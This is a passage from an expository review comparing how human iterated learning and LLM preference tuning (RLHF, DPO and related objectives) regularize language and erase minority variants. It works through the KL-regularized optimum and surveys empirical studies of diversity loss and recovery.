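The participants in this experiment were all adults, yet their small changes accumulated into a regular system within five generations. Strong childhood biases are therefore not necessary for a language to become regular. Hudson Kam and Newport suggested that children, as the stronger regularizers, may do most of the regularizing when new languages form, and Smith and Wonnacott accept that one child can sometimes regularize a language alone.

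### Why common phrases are more regular

In laboratory chains, learners usually see the same number of examples of every form, whereas learners of real languages get far more examples of common expressions than of rare ones. If drift were the main cause of regularity, rare expressions should be the most regular, because small samples lose variation fastest.

Morgan and Levy (2016), in *Frequency-Dependent Regularization in Iterated Learning*, examined 594 English phrases of the form "X and Y" in the Google Books corpus. "Radio and television" outnumbers "television and radio" by only 63 to 37, while "bread and butter" outnumbers "butter and bread" by 99 to 1. General preferences, such as putting the shorter word first, predict moderate ratios between the two orders for most phrases. More common phrases tend to depart further from that prediction, with speakers favouring a single order more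 strongly.

The standard Bayesian chain cannot explain this, since its end point does not depend on how many examples each learner hears. Morgan and Levy confirmed this in simulations with between 10 and 500 examples per generation. They then added a slight production bias, in which the learner estimates how often to use each order and then exaggerates the difference a little when speaking. In their main simulation, this bias turns an intended share of 20% into about 18.6%.

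This small bias was the same for every phrase, but it had much more effect on common ones. A learner who hears a phrase only a few times relies mainly on general preferences, so the slight exaggeration that earlier speakers introduced is lost. A learner who hears it hundreds of times picks up the exaggerated ratio and exaggerates it again. Common phrases can even settle on an order that goes against the general preferences. "Ladies and gentlemen" is an example, since English usually puts words for men first.

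With suitable settings, the model also reproduced the overall distribution of preferences in the corpus. This is good evidence that a production bias could be responsible, but the researchers chose the settings with this distribution in mind, and other mechanisms might also fit it. The result also shows that a wider bottleneck does not always protect a minority variant, because more data reduces accidental loss but also passes on the effects of a consistent bias more faithfully.

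### Learning from several people

Most people learn a language from many speakers, whose biases may differ. Griffiths and Kalish's result extends to an infinite population if each learner has a single teacher. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, modelled learners who hear utterances from different speakers.

His simplest population has two languages, and samplers give one of them a prior probability of 60%. Each learner hears three utterances, with a 5% error rate. With one teacher per learner, the favoured language ends up with 60% of the population, matching the prior. When each utterance can come from a different speaker, one language takes over almost completely. If the two start out equal, the favoured language reaches 98%. But if it starts below about 45%, the other language takes over, even though every learner slightly prefers the favoured one.

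The cause is a kind of conformity that arises because learners assume all the utterances come from one language. A learner who hears two utterances that fit language A and one that fits language B must treat the B utterance as an error. At a 5% error rate, the evidence favours A by 19 to 1, even though A's utterances outnumber B's by only 2 to 1. Each generation therefore overstates the majority, and hearing more utterances makes this worse. With five utterances instead of three, the winning language's share rises from 98.3% to 99.8%.

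Differences between learners also matter. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* summarizes *When extremists win* (2018), in which Navarro and colleagues mixed learners with different biases in the same chain and found that the strongest biases had a disproportionate influence on the result. One plausible reason is that learners with weak biases pass on roughly what they hear, including changes made by strongly biased learners. If so, even a few children in a chain of adults could make a language considerably more regular.

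Smith points out that his result depends on learners who must choose a single language. People can often tell that two speakers talk differently, and a learner who allowed for this would not have to treat the less common language as a mistake.

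## What one round of preference tuning does to a less preferred variant

Unlike human learning, preference tuning has an explicit objective, so researchers can calculate which output distribution would score highest on it. From that distribution, they can tell what one round of tuning would do to a minority variant if training reached that optimum.

### From judgments to probabilities

The calculation begins with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each reply *y* a numerical reward r(y) and assumes that a judge prefers reply A to reply B with probability

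P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If a share *p* of the judgments favour A, the difference is

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

The reward model in RLHF learns rewards that reproduce the judges' choices as closely as possible. If judges prefer one variant 60% of the time, the difference between the two variants' rewards is log 1.5, or about 0.41. An even split gives a difference of zero.

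If π₀ is the reference model's output distribution for a prompt, training then looks for the distribution π that maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The KL penalty is beta times this divergence.

To find the best π, define a new distribution

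π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y))

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*. It is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. The target of preference tuning is therefore the reference probability times exp(reward/beta), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. DPO has the same target. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that DPO uses the rearranged equation to express rewards in terms of the model's probabilities, and that Z cancels when DPO compares two replies to the same prompt.

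For two competing forms, the target odds are

π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result and reports that developers typically set beta between 0.01 and 0.1. At those settings, tuning raises the judges' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

### What happens to a form with a 20% share

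In the example from the first section, the model uses the main form in 80% of its replies and 60% of the judges prefer it, so the reference odds are 4 to 1 and the judges' odds are 1.5 to 1. With beta at 1, the target odds are the product of the two, 6 to 1, and the minority form falls from 20% to 14.3%. With beta at 0.1, the judges' odds are first raised to the tenth power, which gives about 58, so the target odds are about 231 to 1 and the minority form falls to 0.43%.

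The table gives the minority form's target share for other preferences and values of beta.

| Judges who prefer the main form | beta = 1 | beta = 0.1 | beta = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27.3% | 93.5% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 51% | 19.4% | 14.4% | 0.46% |
| 60% | 14.3% | 0.43% | almost 0% |

A 51% preference with beta at 0.01 reduces the less preferred variant's share about as much as a 60% preference with beta at 0.1. A minority variant preferred by 60% of the judges would overtake the main one at any beta below about 0.29. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes beta as determining whether tuning favours replies with higher rewards or replies that are already more likely under the reference model.

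Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta, so values of beta are comparable only between recipes that use the same reward scale. Readers therefore cannot tell from a published beta alone how strongly a model's training favoured the majority.

### Forms that judges like equally

If the judges have no preference, their odds are 1 and the minority form stays at 20% whatever the value of beta, so the objective does not by itself erase equally liked forms. Slocum and colleagues suggest otherwise in a remark about synonyms. They expect the optimal model to choose one of two words nearly all the time even though readers have no strong preference. Under their formula, this happens only if readers slightly prefer one word and beta is very small.

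Real training can easily produce such a lean by accident. If judges are indifferent and developers collect 100 comparisons between the two forms, the split will be 55 to 45 or more uneven about 37% of the time. If a reward model reproduced a 55 to 45 split exactly, then with beta at 0.1 the minority form's target share would be about 3% if the main form had won and 65% if the minority form had won. This is drift, because the outcome depends on which judgments happened to be sampled, but a small beta makes its effect much larger than that of drift from copying 100 examples. Real reward models generalize across many prompts, which should average out some of this noise.

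The result also requires the KL penalty. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that without it, a model that puts all its probability on one of several equally rewarded replies scores as well as a model that uses them all. Nothing in the objective then preserves the minority form. This was true of Olmo 3's final stage of reinforcement learning, which had no KL penalty.

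Even with the penalty, equally rewarded forms can disappear in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number received a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else received 0. Across several values of beta and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one number. In most of those runs it was 1, which the model had favoured before training.

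A strong initial preference for 1 could explain the runs that ended there, because the target distribution preserves the original odds. Chance during training must have affected any run that ended with only 2s, since equal rewards alone cannot make the less likely answer overtake the more likely one. Each update uses a limited batch of the model's own replies, so a number that happens to appear more often in early batches may be reinforced more and become still more common. The experiment did not isolate this mechanism, but it shows that training can remove a variant that the training objective would preserve.

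### When judges favour what is familiar

Judges may also prefer a form simply because it is common. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias. They model the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y)

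where u(y) is the reply's real usefulness and alpha is the strength of the bias. The probability that a base model gives to a reply serves as a measure of how typical the reply is.

To estimate alpha, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical reply was rated more helpful. Alpha was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but typicality may not fully explain their preference. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clumsy reply is likely to be both less typical and less helpful.

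Putting this reward into the formula for the target gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(y)/β)

If two forms are equally useful, tuning still favors the more common one, because it raises their odds in the reference model to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.57 and starting odds of 4 to 1, the minority form falls from 20% to 10.2% when β = 1, and to about 0.009% when β = 0.1. Judges who favor common forms this strongly would prefer the majority form about 69% of the time, so the 60% preference in the example could arise without any difference in quality.

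These figures apply to replies that contain little more than the form itself. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as an average per token, so in a reply of 100 tokens, swapping the main form for the minority form would change it by only a hundredth as much. The minority form would then fall from 20% to about 19% with beta at 0.1, and to 10% with beta at 0.01. Typicality bias should therefore most harm variants that shape a whole reply, such as an unusual structure or a strong dialect, and variants in very short answers.

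More preference data would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve a bias towards conventional replies, because the judges themselves prefer them.

The formula has the same shape as the model in which human learners sharpen their posterior by raising it to a power. People may need a power only slightly above 1. The production bias in Morgan and Levy's main simulation corresponds to a power of about 1.06 for a form with a 20% share. Typicality bias with alpha at 0.57 gives a power of 1.57 when beta is 1 and 6.7 when beta is 0.1.

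The causes differ, however. A learner who sharpens the posterior exaggerates their existing beliefs. In preference tuning, the extra power comes from the judges' taste and the weakness of the KL penalty, so it is a form of selection. Because this selection always favours the more common form, its effects look much like those of a learner biased towards regularity, and one could not tell from the tuned model's output alone which of the two was responsible.

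### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to change the prompt rather than the training. In verbalized sampling, a user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of one joke. They reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list.

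In creative writing, verbalized sampling made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When asked for US states with ordinary prompts, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. Under verbalized sampling, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text.

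Asking for a list may contribute more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all possible answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers per request, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87% when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities, at 94% against 92%. These tests counted the different answers that appeared but did not check whether each appeared at the right rate.

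Replies to both kinds of request suggest that tuned models can still produce many variants that they rarely use unless asked. Neither kind of request changes how a model replies to ordinary prompts, so a later model trained on those ordinary replies would still get few examples of the minority form.

### How general is the collapse?

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the standard objective treats minority preferences unfairly even when the reward model is perfect. They consider a model fair if it uses each reply in proportion to the judges' preference for it, at least where a question has no single correct answer. In the example, a fair model would use the minority form 40% of the time. Standard tuning achieves this only if beta is 1 and the reference model uses both forms equally. Any imbalance in the reference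 model carries over into the result.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. If the reference model gives one of two replies practically no probability, the tuned model will practically never use it, however the judges divide. Raheja and Pochhi use the same term differently, for training without a KL penalty, where the model always gives the reply with the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues also discuss that case, with the example of a reply that 51% of judges prefer and the model then always gives, but their main point is that adding the KL penalty does not solve the problem.

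Xiao and colleagues checked how often the extreme case arises by generating pairs of replies from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and comparing the probabilities within each pair. The reference model usually gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that the length of the replies causes this imbalance, since every additional token lowers a reply's probability.

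That makes the finding less alarming for a minority variant. One ordinary reply can be a million times less probable than another just because it is longer, and both may contain the same word. The relevant quantity for a word is its total probability over all the replies that contain it, which this test did not measure. The finding is more relevant to questions with a few short answers, where each reply is itself a variant.

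GX-Chen and colleagues claim more broadly that the usual settings specify a target with a single peak, and they describe two ways this happens. First, beta can be small while rewards differ. If two replies are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a beta of 0.001 makes the better reply more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Second, rewards can be equal while the reference model strongly favours one reply, and tuning preserves that imbalance at every value of beta.

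Only the first route makes a variant rarer. The second leaves a rare variant as rare as it was. GX-Chen and colleagues count both as collapse because they want every good answer to have a high probability. That aim suits a chemist who needs many candidate drugs, but a linguist who wants a model to reflect how people speak would be content for the variant to stay at its original 20%.

The first route also assumes that training reaches its target. Developers often stop earlier, and Xiao and colleagues accept that this reduces the bias, though it leaves the target unchanged. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance does not reliably fix the bias either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the reversed form of the divergence, which many researchers expected to preserve variety, can also produce a single peak.

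*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every option a nonzero probability, the optimal model under a KL penalty does too. In theory, then, the minority form's probability never reaches zero, but the theorem sets no useful minimum. With a 60% preference and a KL penalty weight (beta) of 0.01, the minority form's target share is less than one in 10¹⁸, too small for it to appear in any realistic number of samples.

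### Objectives that keep more than one form

Several groups have changed the objective so that the best distribution is more varied. Xiao and colleagues drop the KL penalty and maximize the average reward plus the entropy of the model's replies. The experiments on human learners also use entropy to measure variation. The best distribution is then proportional to exp(r(y)), which reproduces the judges' preferences exactly, so they call the method preference matching.

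This formula no longer includes the reference model, which was the main reason for a model to write fluent language. OPT-1.3B trained this way produced unnatural text, with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF (lower values generally mean more natural text). The researchers therefore applied the entropy bonus only to text to which the reference model assigned a reasonably high probability, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

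This version brought the models closer to the reward model's preferences. The remaining mismatch, measured as KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. In both comparisons, however, the replies had lower entropy than under standard RLHF, meaning they were less varied overall. The method's effect on any particular minority form is unknown.

Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, keeps the reference model but gives it a separate weight. The KL penalty combines two terms, one that rewards entropy and one that rewards replies the reference model finds likely. Standard tuning gives both the weight beta. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy term its own weight, here written λ, and the target odds become

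(π₀(A) / π₀(B))^(β/λ) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/λ)

With β at 0.1 and λ at 0.2, a 60% preference would leave the minority form at 6.2%, compared with 0.43% under the standard objective. The method can also offset typicality bias. If the reward contains α log π₀(y), setting λ to α + β gives equally useful forms the same relative odds as in the reference model. A developer would need to know α, which probably varies between datasets and kinds of reply.

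Slocum and colleagues compared their method, Soft Preference Learning, with DPO at various sampling temperatures on Mistral-7B, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Their method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity for all nine pairs of measures. It also helped with hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts, beating standard DPO by 10% with 128 attempts on hard grade-school problems. DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

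In theory, a model represents preferences proportionally when λ is 1, but quality declined before λ reached 1. The researchers suggest that some disagreement in the preference data is random error, which a model filters out when it exaggerates the majority view. If so, they would need to separate errors from real differences in taste in the data before a model could safely match the judges' split.

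GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, sets a threshold for a good reply and gives every reply above it a bonus that exactly cancels its disadvantage under the reference model. All good replies then have the same target probability. In the task of choosing 1 or 2, many of the runs with adjusted rewards produced both numbers almost equally often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a related method, which divides each reward by the probability of the outcome so that the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

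The table compares the targets for the example, with beta at 0.1 where it applies. Soft Preference Learning uses a λ of 0.2, and both forms are above the threshold for Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation.

| Objective | Minority share if 60% prefer the main form | Minority share if judges are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KL penalty | 0.43% | 20% |
| Preference matching | 40% | 50% |
| Soft Preference Learning | 6.2% | 33% |
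| Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation | 50% | 50% |

When judges are evenly split, only the standard objective keeps the minority form at 20%, its share in the text the model learned from. The other objectives make it more common. This may be welcome in fiction or problem-solving, but it would misrepresent a language in which most speakers use the main form.

Lanchantin and colleagues keep DPO's objective but change the pairs it trains on. Ordinarily, developers sample several replies from the model and train it to prefer the one with the highest reward over the one with the lowest. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization, instead trains the model to prefer the rarest of the high-reward replies over the most common of the low-reward ones. They measure rarity by a reply's probability under the model, by word frequency, or by using another model as a judge.

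In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented people, giving each a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before this training, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Every correctly formatted answer received the same reward, so the method mostly taught the model to prefer rare valid answers to common ones. The resulting attributes were up to 45.6% more diverse than after standard DPO. In a second task, generating keywords for a story, diversity rose by up to 74.6% with similar quality.

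This in effect selects for rare forms, the reverse of typicality bias. It sets no target share for them, so it could make a minority variant more common than it is among human speakers. The version that kept sampling new replies from the model during training partly guards against this, because a form that becomes common no longer counts as rare. That version also produced up to 9% more diversity than training on a fixed set of pairs.

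## Which training stages reduce variety, and whether the lost variants can be recovered

The formulas for preference tuning describe the model that training would produce if it reached its target. To find out what training does in practice, researchers sample many replies from a model after each stage and measure how much the replies differ.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, then applied RLHF, and drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both versions. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on whether the summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on general instructions also found no meaningful difference, though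 the researchers suspect their measures work poorly on long replies.

They also tried a stronger KL penalty, and the summaries of each post became even less varied and lower in quality. In theory, a stronger penalty should preserve more variety, so these training runs evidently ended some way from the theoretical target.

Kirk and colleagues measured diversity after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF, but not in the base model, so their results don't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning removed.

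### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues could measure which training stages reduce variety because the developers of Olmo 3 released the intermediate models. They compared the base model with 12 models trained from it, each with seven billion weights. The Think and Instruct lines both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Six other models, called RL-Zero, were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

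Each model wrote 16 replies to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. The main measure was semantic diversity. A separate network converted each reply into a list of numbers, so replies with similar meanings got similar lists. The score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of lists, so identical replies score zero. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

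| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, when it learned to imitate two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and before any judge had compared Olmo's replies. A base model learns from the writing of a vast number of people, whereas this stage trains it to write like two teachers. Much of the loss that people attribute to preference tuning may therefore come from a narrow choice of teachers. Selection could still have contributed indirectly, since the teachers had themselves been post-trained and may already have dropped forms that judges disfavoured or that earned low rewards.

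The Instruct line's 38% loss is a net figure because the line inherited the Think line's 62% loss and then regained some variety. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the score fell from 0.353 in the base model to 0.119 in the Think model, then rose to 0.327 in the Instruct model. DPO then cut it to 0.158.

On average, DPO removed 23 of the 62 percentage points that the Instruct line still had, or more than a third. In the Think line, it removed about a tenth of what was left. The two lines ended at similar levels. Preference tuning apparently removes more variety when it starts from a more varied model.

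The RL-Zero result is harder to interpret because these models kept their variety partly by changing so little in training. They solved between 50% and 61% of grade-school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. An AI judge found their stories about as good as the base model's, but preferred those of the finished Think and Instruct models 97% of the time. No line applied DPO directly to the base model, so the study does not show how much variety preference tuning would remove without imitation first.

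On story prompts, the Think model's stories became more varied in phrasing but more similar in content. Its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Neither score tracks particular variants, so a model could stop using "couch" even while both scores rose. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot identify which perspectives a model has lost.

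### How much of the loss was errors

Some of the base model's variety consisted of wrong answers, which are not worth keeping. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all 16 replies and then among only the correct ones. If training had removed only errors, the correct replies would have stayed as varied as before.

They estimate that 83% of the loss was a real narrowing of correct answers when the task was to follow precise instructions, such as to use a required format. The estimate was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another.

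This separation isn't possible for stories and contested questions, because many different replies are acceptable. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and controversial subjects, the finished Think model kept 22% of the base model's diversity. An AI judge preferred its replies to the base model's 94% of the time. Base models often drift off the subject, and irrelevant replies count as diverse, so the 78% loss probably overstates how many legitimate answers disappeared.

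### Favourites that the base model already had

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) had Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The replies were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more so. Supervised fine-tuning might have created this similarity, but they argue that it merely brought out preferences the base model already had.

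They then fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of these metaphors was about the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The tuned model still had clear favourite metaphors for most of the topics, such as time as a river.

Next, they added a single metaphor about each test topic to the training data, which helped the model's most common image far more than a minority variant. When the added metaphor used the most common image, that image appeared in 48–92% of the metaphors the model then wrote, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1–12%. A single copy of an outlandish metaphor, "Time is a sandwich", had no effect, and the model needed five to seven copies to pick up an image of this kind.

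The base models also produced some metaphors much more often than others, though this depended on the prompt. Given a plain opening such as "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama's base model produced a wide range of images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, it compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, and Olmo 3's base model compared time to a thief in 85%. The weights had not changed, so this is conditioned variation, in which the model writes varied metaphors in some contexts and stock ones when the text sounds like a helpful assistant. Post-training may largely work by making the assistant context permanent.

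The source of these favourites is unclear. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the pretraining text did not predict them. Recent pretraining text contains replies by earlier assistants, so a preference that exists before post-training may come from older post-trained models. The experiments covered only one kind of writing and five topics, and all the fine-tuning used a single base model and a small dataset.

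In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story, with no further instructions, and collected 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 particular words, and 51% contained "lighthouse". The name Elias occurred 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 times in published novels and 4 times in the fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining text.

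A minority variant seems to have become dominant, since even in Olmo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories (3.9%) contained any of the 11 words. The proportion was 3% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8% among the preferred replies for DPO and 11% in the reinforcement learning data.

Selection could raise a form from 3.9% to 88% if beta were 0.1 and 63% of judges preferred it, but nobody has measured such a preference. Hamilton and Mimno counted these words only in the preferred reply of each DPO pair, so their figures do not show whether the rejected replies used them less often. They speculate that training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories. Because people usually ask for a particular kind of story, the few generic stories in the data may also have an outsized influence on what a model writes when it gets no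 instructions.

### Whether the variants are gone or only unexpressed

Suppressing the Think models' written reasoning did not restore variety in most tasks. In summaries, however, Karouzos and colleagues' detailed figures show that it restored 84% of the lost variety for Reddit posts, and 69% and 21% for two sets of news articles. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the restored variety may have been mistakes.

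Another way to look for hidden variants is to ask a model about them. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose one option 70% of the time and another 30%. In 200 separate requests, it chose the first option every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

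That description is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, since the prompt contained the numbers. A test with 100 questions from American opinion polls is more informative, because GPT-4o had to supply the percentages itself. Jang and colleagues measured its error as the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the public's. The error was 22% when the model estimated the distribution directly, and 46% when it answered in the roles of 100 people and the researchers tallied the answers. The model could therefore report roughly how common an opinion was even when it rarely expressed that opinion.

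Smaller models from several companies were also worse at sampling after post-training than before it. In Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the average error in sampling from distributions stated in the prompt was 24% in the base model, 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after DPO and 44% after reinforcement learning. DPO, a form of preference tuning, increased the error about as much as supervised fine-tuning did. This test measures something narrower than the diversity of ordinary replies, so the two Olmo studies do not contradict each other.

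Jang and colleagues applied various fractions of the weight change from supervised fine-tuning to Olmo 2's base model. The error rose as the fraction grew, and was still rising when they applied 125% of the change. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, reset selected layers of tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to their pretrained weights, and the replies became more varied with little loss of quality. Anyone who has the base model can therefore undo some of the loss. But because the restored weights come from the base model, this result does not show that the tuned weights had kept the lost variety.

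### Can prompts and personas bring out minority forms?

If a variant depends on the speaker, describing a speaker who would use it in the prompt should make the model more likely to produce it. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas with an age, sex, race, education, income and political party, and asked some of them the same question 50 times. For 57% of the persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. One real person might well be that consistent, but each description fits many people who disagree with one another.

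Changing the order of the options and the phrasing of the question reduced the overall error from 46% to 36% and brought the differences between Democratic and Republican personas closer to those between real voters. Jang and colleagues point out that this method only redistributes probability among answers to which the model already assigns some. It could not restore an opinion that the model had lost altogether.

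Raising the temperature is less effective. In some of their tests, GPT-4o favoured one answer so strongly that a 70:30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the maximum is 2. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a research overview, reports that higher temperatures add more incoherence than novelty, and that adjusting such settings does not remove the sameness, which is especially pronounced for minoritized groups.

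Banning a model's most common answer tends to make another answer dominant. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of requests for a random number from 1 to 100, and when Jang and colleagues banned 42, it chose 37 in 52% of requests. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found the same pattern in stories by 20 models. When they banned the most common names, other names became common in their place, and the proportion of names used by real people fell by more than half.

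Another approach worked much better. The model wrote a story with blanks for the names, then proposed several sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling. A program chose among the sets, avoiding names the model had already used often. The chance that two characters from a model's stories shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of this improvement came from the first two steps, before the program took earlier names into account. The models could evidently still produce many names that they rarely use in ordinary stories.

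### Retraining on human answers

Further training can also change the ordinary replies themselves. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes four small models that learned from people's answers to three large opinion surveys. The study measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

C(p) = Σ pᵢ²

The chance that two answers match is 0.5 when answers split evenly between two options and 1 when they all agree. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make answers more repetitive. One model started near the human level, became more than twice as repetitive as people early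 in training, and then recovered.

The same treatment corrected too much variety. In a test on programming problems, two of the models initially wrote more varied solutions than human programmers did, and fine-tuning on human solutions brought them closer to the human level. A theorem in the paper helps explain why training can work in both directions. If p is the human distribution and q is the model's, then

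|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

where KL(p‖q) is the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the human one. If fine-tuning makes this divergence small enough, the model's variety must come close to the human level.

A model can match a population's collision probability without recovering the right variants. For example, a model that uses two forms in a ratio of 20:80 has the same collision probability, 0.68, as a population that uses them 80:20. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning recovered variants the models had already learned or taught them new ones. On one survey, the researchers evaluated 18,270 combinations of question and demographic group, far more than the 3,000 examples could cover. The models must have generalized, either by drawing on what they had already learned about these groups or by learning to spread their answers more widely.

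Fine-tuning for a particular population does not always have this effect. In *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), training on cultural instruction data brought models' answers closer to those of the target cultures but made the answers less diverse. This may be because survey data preserve disagreement between respondents, whereas instruction data often give only one answer to each question.

### Why a successor can still lose the form

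Models that can list or describe variants they seldom use resemble the six-year-olds in Schwab and colleagues' experiment, who simplified only when they had to speak. The causes probably differ. The children seemed to have trouble retrieving forms, whereas a language model assigns a probability to each form every time it writes, and training has made one of those probabilities very small. In both cases, though, the next learner receives only what the last one produced.

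In the earlier example with beta at 0.1, preference tuning cut the minority form's target share from 20% to 0.43%. If a successor trains on 100 replies in which the form could have appeared, there is a 65% chance that none of them contains it. With 1,000 replies, the chance is still about 1.3%. If the form had stayed at 20%, it would almost certainly have appeared even in 100 replies. Once selection has made a form rare enough, drift can therefore eliminate it.

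The successor may still learn the form from human text or inherit it through a base model's weights. The earlier model can list the form when asked, but this affects the successor only if such lists enter the training data. A developer who wanted to pass the form on could train the successor on those lists or on human writing instead of relying on the earlier model's ordinary replies.

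## Retraining on a model's own output without selection

A form can also disappear from a chain of models when nobody ranks or filters their output. Researchers study this by training each model on whatever the previous one wrote. These chains are the closest machine counterpart to the human experiments with *fip* and *tay*.

### How model collapse develops

The three errors behind model collapse accumulate over generations, and Shumailov and colleagues consider sampling error the main one. A finite sample leaves out some of what a model could have written, so the next model cannot learn it.

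A network that is too simple for its data can add to the problem. A single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, for example, will be wrong however much data there is. On its own, this error would appear in the first generation and get no worse, since one bell curve can reproduce the output of another. Training can also introduce error, because the method that adjusts the weights may favour certain solutions even with unlimited examples and a network that could represent them exactly.

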